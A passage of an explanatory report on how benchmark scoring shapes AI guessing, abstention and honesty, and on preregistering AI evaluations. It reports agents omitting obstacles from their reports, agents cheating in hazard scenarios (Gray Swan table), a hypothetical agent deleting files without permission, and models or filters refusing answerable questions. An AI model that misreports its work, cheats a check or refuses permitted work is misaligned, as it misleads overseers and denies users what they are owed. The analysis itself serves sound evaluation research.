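The table shows what each model did with 100 questions. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly right answers. The April 2026 results come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) and its *AA-Omniscience* results page, and the last two rows come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some figures are calculated from the net score, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

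| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
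| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Google's models changed most. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro but gave just over half as many wrong answers. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. That rate counts for 6.25% of the index, so the fall added 2.4 points to the model's score, and the model led the index by four points.

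Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the revised questions, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, got more questions right and guessed a little more often. In October, Carbon took first place on both AA-Omniscience and the whole index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

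A developer could also succeed without fixing the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the index by three points in April even though its hallucination rate was 86%. Its net score was 14 points higher than its predecessor's, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. If it had matched Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate of 36% without losing any correct answers, it would have gained another three index points.

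Anthropic's models had some of the lowest hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched, but later top scores came more from knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record net score in June to high accuracy rather than few hallucinations. Fable 5.1 then had a hallucination rate of about 69% on the revised questions. As a safety measure, both models sent some questions to another Anthropic model (9% of AA-Omniscience questions for Fable 5), so the results partly reflect that other model.

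Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 did better depends on the penalty for false answers. Carbon leads 54 to 46 on the net score, but with the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, the two would be almost level, at about 56 and 57. In every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets about nine more right but also gives about 17 more false answers. Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer it, but anyone else would have to accept the extra false answers.

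### Did the scoring cause the change?

Google's results are what we would expect if developers respond to penalties for wrong answers. But Artificial Analysis changed the test during the year, and there is no public evidence that Google reduced guessing because of the test.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell as a result, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. However, removing easy questions should affect accuracy more than the hallucination rate, which excludes questions that a model gets right. Google's improvement also began before the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate fell to 50% on the original questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon*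 (2026), published on 30 September, attributed that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

But those gains were mostly due to other abilities. Argon scored 53 on the index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Non-hallucination made up 5% of the index by then, so even a fall in the hallucination rate from 50% to 4% would have added only 2.3 of those points.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced the language model that graded the answers, and reported that most models moved by less than a point on the index. This doesn't rule out a large effect on measured hallucination rates, because non-hallucination then had a weight of only 4%. If the new grader had shifted a model's hallucination rate by 20 percentage points, the index would have moved by only 0.8 points.

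General improvements in training could also have reduced guessing, but greater knowledge alone probably didn't. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 were the most accurate models of their time and still guessed often. Google therefore probably changed something that affects when its models answer, perhaps because customers had complained or its models' high hallucination rates had attracted attention in January.

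Google's models may also have become better at following the benchmark's instruction to admit ignorance. If so, they might guess more when an ordinary user asks a question without that instruction. Most of the benchmark's questions are private, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of the index based on private material to 40% to make the tests harder to game. Private questions make it difficult for developers to train a model on the answers, but developers could still train it to abstain whenever it sees similar instructions.

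A stronger test would compare similar models from developers who faced the penalty and developers who didn't. No such comparison exists, because every major developer's models appear in the same index. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same scoring as Google, but their leading models didn't show the same steady decline. The index may have given Google an extra reason to act, but models could succeed without a low rate of guessing.

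### Experiments that changed the reward

Researchers can test the effect of incentives more directly by training copies of the same model with different rewards. In *TruthRL*, a 2025 paper, Wei and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values as in AA-Omniscience's net score. They compared this with ordinary training that rewarded only right answers. Across four tests of factual knowledge, the new reward reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and raised a combined measure of truthfulness by 21.1%. Models from different developers improved, both with and without documents to consult.

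The reward is the most likely cause because the rest of the training was the same. This is better evidence than the history of AA-Omniscience, where everything changed at once. But the researchers set the reward themselves, whereas a public benchmark influences a model only if its developer decides to train for it. The size of the penalty also matters, since the copy that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.

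In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also from 2025, Damani and colleagues had a model always answer but also state its confidence. It earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence. As with the Brier score, which uses the same squared difference, the model does best on average by stating its actual estimate of the chance that it is right.

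The reward includes a point for correctness, so a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence earns nothing, although its Brier score would be perfect. A model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so it still benefits from finding a better answer. Damani and colleagues found that their method greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on types of question not used in training, while ordinary training made calibration worse.

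That side effect of ordinary training also appeared in *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that combines 20 datasets. Many of these contain questions that nobody could answer as written because they lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise or ask about something unknown. A word problem might, for example, ask how long a journey takes without giving the speed. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of that training.

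This fits the idea that rewarding only right answers trains a model to answer everything. Carefully written instructions increased abstention but did not solve the problem. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models abstain. Their tests also measured something different from what AA-Omniscience measures, since every AA-Omniscience question has an answer and the model only has to judge whether it can answer correctly.

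### How widely have penalties spread?

The index has nine benchmarks, and only AA-Omniscience's non-hallucination score, which makes up 5% of the total, gives explicit credit for abstaining. Models also have to state how confident they are on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, but the index counts only whether the answer is right.

This limits how much accuracy a developer would give up to reduce guessing. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA by 7 percentage points. If a similar technique lowered a model's accuracy by 7 points on both AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, its index score would fall by 1.4 points. Offsetting that would require a 28-point drop in its hallucination rate. This might be possible for a model that guesses often, such as GPT-5.5, but not for Carbon, whose rate is already 11%.

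A combined score can also hide guessing from readers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* describes the index as a weighted average of ten evaluations, including AA-Omniscience. Someone who saw only the total would learn that GPT-5.5 ranked first, but not that it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on questions it couldn't answer correctly. The net score Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative, but developers have no shared standard for reporting errors and abstentions.

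Some newer benchmarks do penalize errors by taking away credit the model would otherwise have earned. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs separately from the index, tests agents on legal work. Even a document that meets every requirement scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, such as an important factual claim that isn't in the case files. In FrontierCode, a programming benchmark in the index, an attempt scores zero if it fails an essential check or if the agent looked up the solution.

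These rules remove the reward for work that looks good but contains a serious falsehood. However, they still give a false answer the same score as no answer, which is zero. A lawyer would much rather read "I couldn't find the contract date" than an invented date, but an agent that expects to fail loses no points by inventing one.

In AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office software, the incentive to stop grows as an agent completes more of a task. An agent's score is the share of objectives it completes, but it scores zero if it breaks a safeguard, for example by changing a record it should have left alone. Suppose it has completed 80% of the objectives and could attempt the last 20% with some risk of breaking a safeguard. Stopping earns 0.8 and a successful attempt earns 1, so the attempt raises the expected score only if the risk is below 20%. An agent that has completed nothing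 has no credit to lose, so any attempt with a chance of success raises its expected score. The penalty is therefore weakest when an agent is completely stuck, which is when an honest report would be most useful.

### When an agent can't finish

For an agent, the equivalent of "I don't know" is reporting that it could not do the task. Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark partly because models should never make up facts, but it pointed out that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as programming. An agent can reasonably try a repair that may not work, but it is dishonest to report success when the repair failed, or to leave out the part that failed.

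Some benchmarks now let agents admit failure. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work, an agent can either submit its files or call a tool that abandons the task with a short explanation. The instructions allow this if, for example, a necessary file is missing or the request makes no sense, but not "to escape difficulty". GDPval-AA, a similar benchmark, also lets an agent abandon a task.

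Having the tool is an improvement, but the published scoring rules mention no credit for using it correctly. AA-Briefcase grades only work that an agent submits, so an agent that abandons a task presumably gets nothing. Submitting a plausible report with invented figures might satisfy some of the grading criteria. Designers could correct this by including a few impossible tasks, such as analysing a missing spreadsheet, and giving full marks for identifying the problem. Mixing these with similar tasks that can be done would also show which agents give up too easily.

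Recent models still sometimes don't mention their failures. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user might rely on an analysis without knowing that the agent never saw half the data. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could often report the obstacle when told to.

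Cheating is a related problem, since an agent that can't do a task honestly may find another way to appear successful. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes agents' cheating rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
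| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates vary so widely that frequent cheating can't be an inevitable result of current training methods. Two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points. The rates come from scenarios designed to test for hazards, so they don't measure how often the same agents cheat in everyday work. We also can't tell from them which differences in training produced the gap.

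GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, but OpenAI found that it was one of the two models that had become worse at mentioning obstacles. An agent can follow the rules and still give its user a false impression of what it achieved. A benchmark that penalizes cheating would catch this only if it also compared the agent's final report with what had happened.

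## Can AI evaluations be registered before their results are known?

Evaluators can register a test before running it, but they rarely do. Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing, but it doesn't stop a developer from testing ten versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Machine-learning researchers tried a form of registered report at workshops in 2020 and 2021, which produced only a few dozen studies. Several proposals from 2026 would bring parts of the format into AI evaluation. The hardest problem is that developers can often run a test privately before they register it.

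### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that scores models by user votes. Users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested several unreleased models there at once and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private models on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

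Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained those places by luck. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The site's operators disputed much of the paper. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that any developer could test models privately under a policy published in March 2024. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing raised a score by about 100 points, because Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulation is also weak evidence because the paper reports a gain of 100 points from 10 variants in one place and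 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote.

The gap between the identical copies was probably due to chance, since their margins of error overlapped. But a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that chance. LMArena's point about new votes is stronger, because a lucky score fades if people keep testing the model. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. A fixed benchmark has no new votes, so a lucky score can stay on the leaderboard indefinitely. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

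Developers can also publish the score of a model that the public can't use. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation and substantially different from the version it released. In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

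Outsiders seldom know how many versions a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) adapted Rosenthal's approach to the file-drawer problem to calculate how many hidden attempts it would take before luck could explain a published lead. The number depends on how similar the hidden versions are. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so in their examples, trying 27 versions gave a developer the same chance of a lucky score as only 5 to 19 unrelated attempts.

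Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance, even assuming no secret testing. This is partly because a list of 395 models has many near-ties. With gaps this small, a developer would need little luck to move up a place, though the finding doesn't show that developers hid results.

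Independent checks are also scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps, but readers often can't check, because in 96.5% of cases the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

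### How the best of ten runs misleads

An evaluator makes many choices that can change a score. The table lists some that could change after the first results come in.

| Choice | What an evaluator could do after seeing results |
|---|---|
| Model version | Test several and report the best |
| Prompt | Reword the instructions until the score rises |
| Scaffold (the software and tools around the model) | Add a tool or more memory |
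| Number of attempts | Allow retries, or count only the best attempt |
| Grader | Change the model that marks the answers, or its instructions |
| Scoring rule | Change the penalty for errors or leave out abstentions |

The scoring rule alone can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its accuracy is 50%, or 71% if the evaluator leaves out the abstentions. With a penalty of 1 point for each error it scores 30, and with a penalty of 3 it scores −10. An evaluator could defend any of these figures, so readers need to know whether the evaluator chose the scoring rule before seeing the results.

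Repeated runs cause a different problem. A model's answers usually vary a little from run to run, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model averages 70% on a benchmark, and its score varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer reports only the best run, the expected score rises with the number of runs:

| Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
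| 2 | 71.1% |
| 5 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 73.1% |
| 20 | 73.7% |

Suppose a rival model averages 72%, with the same variation. If both developers run the test once, the weaker model comes out ahead about 24% of the time. If the weaker model's developer reports the best of ten runs against the rival's single run, that rises to about 68%. The developer could remove the inflation by averaging the ten runs, or by testing the model again and reporting the new score, which would be 70% on average. If the ten runs used different versions of the model, part of the gain might be real, and a fresh test of the best version would show how much.

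Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can change a result. The paper covers behavioural experiments, which study how AI systems negotiate or make judgements. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The test had 2,430 combinations of nine models, three types of system prompt, three distances between the initial number and the answer, three ways of presenting the initial number, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some combinations showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have chosen three models that agreed and presented them as a check on each other.

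Vaccaro acknowledges that benchmarks leave less room for this because their questions and measures are usually fixed. But evaluators can still choose the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and an extra run often costs very little.

### What machine learning has tried

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, after a small trial in computer vision. The organisers thought reviewers cared too much about whether a method beat the best existing benchmark score. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* argues that researchers often leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures.

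The format was close to the registered report used by journals. A second review checked whether the authors had made a good-faith attempt to do what they proposed. In the 2021 round, authors had a little over six months between the decision on their proposal and the deadline for results.

PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 completed papers from the first workshop. For the second, the organisers accepted ten proposals in 2021, according to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists results papers for only three of them. The other seven teams may have dropped their projects or published elsewhere. These lists don't show how many hypotheses failed, so we can't tell from them whether the format led researchers to report more negative results.

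The workshop's reward may have been too small. A team with a strong result could hope to publish at the main conference, which would probably do more for its members' careers. The null-results journals had the same difficulty. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe the preregistration workshops as small, with few submissions compared with the main conferences. They add that AI publications don't require preregistration and that AI researchers seldom publish negative results.

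Other workshops have asked for negative results without requiring a plan. The I Can't Believe It's Not Better initiative held one at NeurIPS in 2022, inviting researchers who thought the field put too much emphasis on "tables with shiny bold numbers" (ICBINB, 2022). Another NeurIPS workshop challenged participants to debunk common beliefs about deep learning. Researchers can present failures at such workshops, but readers still can't tell which failures were never submitted.

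Preregistration is still rare in tests of AI safety, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent." That study, which examined how the software around a model affects its measured safety, was itself preregistered. It specified beforehand that two set-ups would count as equivalent if their results differed by no more than two percentage points. A limit like this can make a null result informative, because readers can distinguish evidence that any difference is negligible from a test that was too small to detect a larger one. The study also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect.

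A few developers of smaller systems have adopted similar practices. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system that writes personalized content, fixed its dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping rules before the formal test. It also limited the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt in the record.

### Three proposals from 2026

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the rules for excluding answers. They must also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. If they plan to test several models, they must name them all in advance and report every result. Registering three models and reporting all three gives stronger evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked.

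The template also covers refusals, which evaluators can retry, exclude or count as a separate category. The choice matters for rewarding honest non-answers because an evaluator who repeats a question until the model stops saying "I don't know" turns its abstentions into guesses.

Evaluation Cards improve reporting after a test by combining published information about a model, a benchmark and a test run into one record and flagging missing details. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their list of what a full evaluation report should cover, but they leave commitments made before a test to separate registries, and the online tool draws mainly on published documents. A card can therefore help readers see that a prompt or setting wasn't reported, but not that the developer discarded other scores.

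The third proposal, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), sets out 33 guidelines for studies that randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of others. For stronger claims, it recommends that an independent party, such as a journal or auditor, confirm that the preregistration was complete and dated before data collection. Few journals made such checks on medical trial registrations. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. They don't cover benchmarks, but benchmark operators could use the same kind of check.

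### What a registered AI evaluation would fix in advance

Suppose an independent evaluator wants to know whether a company's new model gives fewer false medical answers than its current one. This hypothetical plan for the test combines parts of these proposals with the scoring rules that reward abstention.

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Main question | Does the new model score higher than the current one when errors lose 3 points? |
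| Models | Exact versions of both, available to the public |
| Questions | 1,200 new questions that the company has not seen |
| Set-up | Full prompt, the same tools for both models, no retries |
| Runs | Three for each model, with the average as the result |
| Grader | A named model with fixed instructions, and doctors to check a sample of its marks |
| Scoring | 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −3 for an error, all stated in the question |
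| Unreadable answers | Score 0, with their number reported separately |
| Quality check | The current model gets between 20% and 90% of the questions right |
| Publication | Every score appears within 30 days, whatever it shows |

The penalty of 3 sets the guessing threshold at 75%. The evaluator could also report penalties of 1 and 9, as long as the plan named them and identified 3 as the main one. The evaluator should also commit in the plan to reporting the shares of right answers, errors and abstentions, so that readers who prefer another penalty can calculate the score themselves.

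A null result means little if the evaluation has too few questions. If the current model gives false answers to 20% of questions and the new one to 15%, the evaluator needs about 1,200 questions to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. This calculation treats the two models' answers as independent. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise.

The quality check, as in a registered report, shows whether the test could have detected an improvement.

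Registering a plan publicly would make any changes to it visible, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to publish the scores. To ensure publication, an evaluator or leaderboard operator would have to make a promise like a journal's in-principle acceptance, and the company would have to give up its right to withdraw. Singh and colleagues recommended a similar rule for Chatbot Arena, making every score permanent on submission, including those of private models. They also suggested a public limit on how many private models a developer can test at once, such as three. LMArena agreed to clarify its rules but said it has always published results only for models that are publicly available.

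### Can registration keep up with new models?

Reviewing a study plan can take a journal months, and a developer may have released a new model by then. But referees could review a benchmark's questions, prompt and scoring once, and the evaluator could then apply the same plan to each new release.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a method that makes use of the rapid releases. Researchers who use language models to classify data could adjust a prompt until it gives the result they want. Under this method, they first register their whole procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the procedure on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody can have adjusted the procedure to suit that model, because it wasn't available at registration. For the 20 models in the study, the median wait would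 have been 10.3 days.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, though the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, although the later day was no more likely to have fewer. A false result on one model did not recur on the next in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) on the first task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the second. In the part of the study the researchers preregistered, it did not recur in six of seven cases.

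The second figure, from the food task, provides little evidence that prompts tuned to one model fail on the next. A false result on that task meant that a model picked the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model choosing at random would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false results would disappear on a second test anyway. The method still works in those cases, because a fresh test removes lucky results.

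Waiting for the next model also suits independent evaluators better than developers, because a developer knows which of its models is coming next and can train that model towards a registered test. Keeping the questions private would help only if the developer can't see them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and how the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 results.

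### Exploration and private rehearsals

Much AI evaluation is exploratory. A safety tester may find a dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and shouldn't have to wait for a registered plan before reporting it. Vaccaro proposes labelling such findings as exploratory and then registering a second test to confirm them. If the tester found that an agent sometimes deletes files without permission, the second test could measure how often this happens in 500 new tasks. Plans can also include rules for adapting a test, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot model gets more than 90% right.

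Vaccaro quotes another objection, from Horton and colleagues, who doubt the benefit of registration "when it costs \$1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". But such a low cost makes it easy to run a test ten times and keep the best score. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because other people can repeat the final test without learning about the nine before it.

The most serious objection is that a developer can run the test privately, see that its model does well and only then register a plan. Journals have some protection because referees often ask for changes to the plan, and a study that was already finished may then have to be redone. This protection is weaker for AI evaluations, since rerunning a benchmark with a changed prompt may take only an afternoon. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose earlier tests and confirm that data collection hasn't begun, but this makes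 lying riskier only if somebody can find out.

An independent evaluator could strengthen registration by writing new questions after the developer has registered the plan and named the model. The developer could still rehearse privately on older questions to estimate how well its model might do, but picking the luckiest of ten runs would no longer inflate the final score. It could also refuse to register any model that did badly in rehearsal, so good models would be overrepresented in published results even if each score was accurate.

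Leaderboard operators can see some of these rehearsals because they have records of private tests run on their own sites. They could publish the number of versions each developer tried without naming unreleased models. Readers could then use Yang and Chen's method to judge whether a lead was large enough to be meaningful after that many attempts, although they would still have to assume how similar the versions were. The published numbers would leave out tests that companies run on their own computers.

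## Where does the comparison between journals and benchmarks break down?

Journals publish a registered report whatever the study finds, but a benchmark that gave every answer the same score would measure nothing. This reform therefore suits the people who run evaluations better than the models they test. Some other differences make reform easier in AI, because evaluators know the right answers and can retest the same model. Users may be a bigger obstacle. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with non-answers, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones.

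### Paying for the method or for the answer

Referees of a study plan don't know whether the hypothesis is true, so a journal can sensibly promise the same reward for either result. Benchmark designers already know the answers to their questions. If a test of 100 questions gave one point per question, whether the answer was right, wrong or missing, every model would score 100. If it gave one point for right answers and abstentions but nothing for errors, a model could get a perfect score by never answering.

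Evaluators can still apply the journals' principle by promising to publish a model's score whether it is high or low, but they also need to penalize the model's errors.

Benchmark designers know the correct answers, so a benchmark can deduct points for a false answer immediately, while a false positive in a journal may go unnoticed for years. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, 11.4% of responses were wrong. With a penalty of 10, only 2.75% were wrong, but abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Knowing the answers weakens the case for copying registered reports and strengthens the case for penalizing errors.

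### What a non-answer is worth

A null result from a good trial is evidence about the supplement it tested, but a model's "I don't know" about that supplement shows only that this model wasn't sure, and another model might be.

An abstention is more useful when the user has somewhere else to take the question. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a model, each trained with a smaller penalty than the one before. They gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious copy first and passed it to the next copy whenever one abstained.

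| Copies available | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious only | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |
| First two | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% |
| First four | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| All five | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% |

The whole sequence averaged only 1.58 attempts per problem. The fifth copy, trained without a penalty, raised the share of right answers by 1.4 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 3.1. Someone who wanted fewer errors could stop after four copies and give the remaining problems to a person.

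Abstentions therefore deserve some credit, but less than right answers. This weakens the case for treating abstentions like null results, which can be worth as much as positive ones. The case for penalizing false answers is unaffected, because they mislead people just as false positives do.

### Careers and training runs

Researchers adapt slowly to new incentives, but a developer can change a small model in an afternoon. Eight years after the first psychology journals offered registered reports, most journals offering the format had not yet published one. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model to answer medical questions, each copy took roughly three to four hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

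This speed strengthens the case for reform, because researchers can quickly find out whether a scoring rule works and try another if it doesn't. One badly chosen rule, with a penalty of 10, led the medical copy to abstain on 99.6% of the questions, which would make it useless as a medical assistant. Abstaining made sense under that rule, since answering raised the copy's expected score only when it was at least 91% likely to be right, and even the most reliable of the other copies got only 87% of its answers right.

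Announcing a new rule may also do little until developers train models for it. Before any penalty training, Mohamadi and colleagues told the medical model that it would lose 5 points for an error instead of 1. Its abstention rate fell slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%, when the higher penalty should have raised it. They also trained a single model on mathematics to adjust to whatever penalty the question stated, but it adjusted only weakly and behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

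Larger models may do better, as the leading models did in Kalai and colleagues' experiment on factual questions. If they don't, a developer who trains for many benchmarks with different penalties could end up with a model that suits the average benchmark but few users.

### Not knowing and not answering

A referee can compare a registered report with its plan and notice a missing outcome. It is harder to tell whether a model's abstention was justified. The model may lack the answer, but it may also have ended its attempt early, or a safety filter may have blocked the question.

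Some models decline far too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions from their experiment on logic puzzles. Of these, 59% included a reference to time or effort, such as "This is taking too long," and only 23% included a statement that the puzzle was too hard. In one case, a copy of the model trained with a penalty of 10 produced the same reasoning as the copy trained without one, but abstained one step before the solution. The stated reasons were similar whether or not the abstention had avoided an error, so they are poor evidence of why a model abstained.

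A better check is to give the same problems to a model that almost always answers. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with their mathematics problems, using the copy trained without a penalty. It got 88.5% of all the problems right, but only 34% of the 154 on which the copy trained with a penalty of 1 had usually abstained. The penalized copy had therefore abstained mostly on hard problems. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 had abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalized copy got 75% of those right, so many of them were problems a similar model could solve. But with 10 points deducted per error, answering all 878 at that accuracy would still have lost points overall.

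How a question offers the option to abstain can also affect how a model answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a choice on true-or-false logic questions. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Cerulean", had a similar effect. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option made little difference.

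Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues took as evidence that they could have answered the first time. This is only partly convincing, because blind guessing gets half of such questions right, so a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain anyway. "Unknown" can also be a real answer to a logic question, meaning that the premises don't settle it, so some of these responses may have been mistakes rather than abstentions. The result with random words is harder to dismiss.

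*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) introduces a test that distinguishes excessive caution from guessing. Each multiple-choice question appears in two versions. One includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with an additional wrong answer, so abstaining is the only correct response. A model that abstains equally often on both versions isn't responding to whether the right answer is there.

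It isn't always clear what it means for a model to know something. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize right answers from a model's internal activity. By their measure, the models held about 40% more knowledge internally than their output probabilities showed. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model that said "I don't know" to one of those questions would not be withholding an answer it could, in practice, have given the user.

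Safety filters are a simpler case, because the model may be able to answer the blocked questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's filters stopped many science questions from reaching Claude Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 93% when another Anthropic model answered the blocked questions. When the evaluator, Vals AI, counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. A benchmark that gave credit for every refusal would reward a developer for blocking questions its model could answer.

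All this weakens the case for automatically crediting every abstention. But evaluators can rerun a model with a different penalty or without the option to abstain, and journals have no equivalent way to test a researcher's decision to leave out a result.

### What users want to hear

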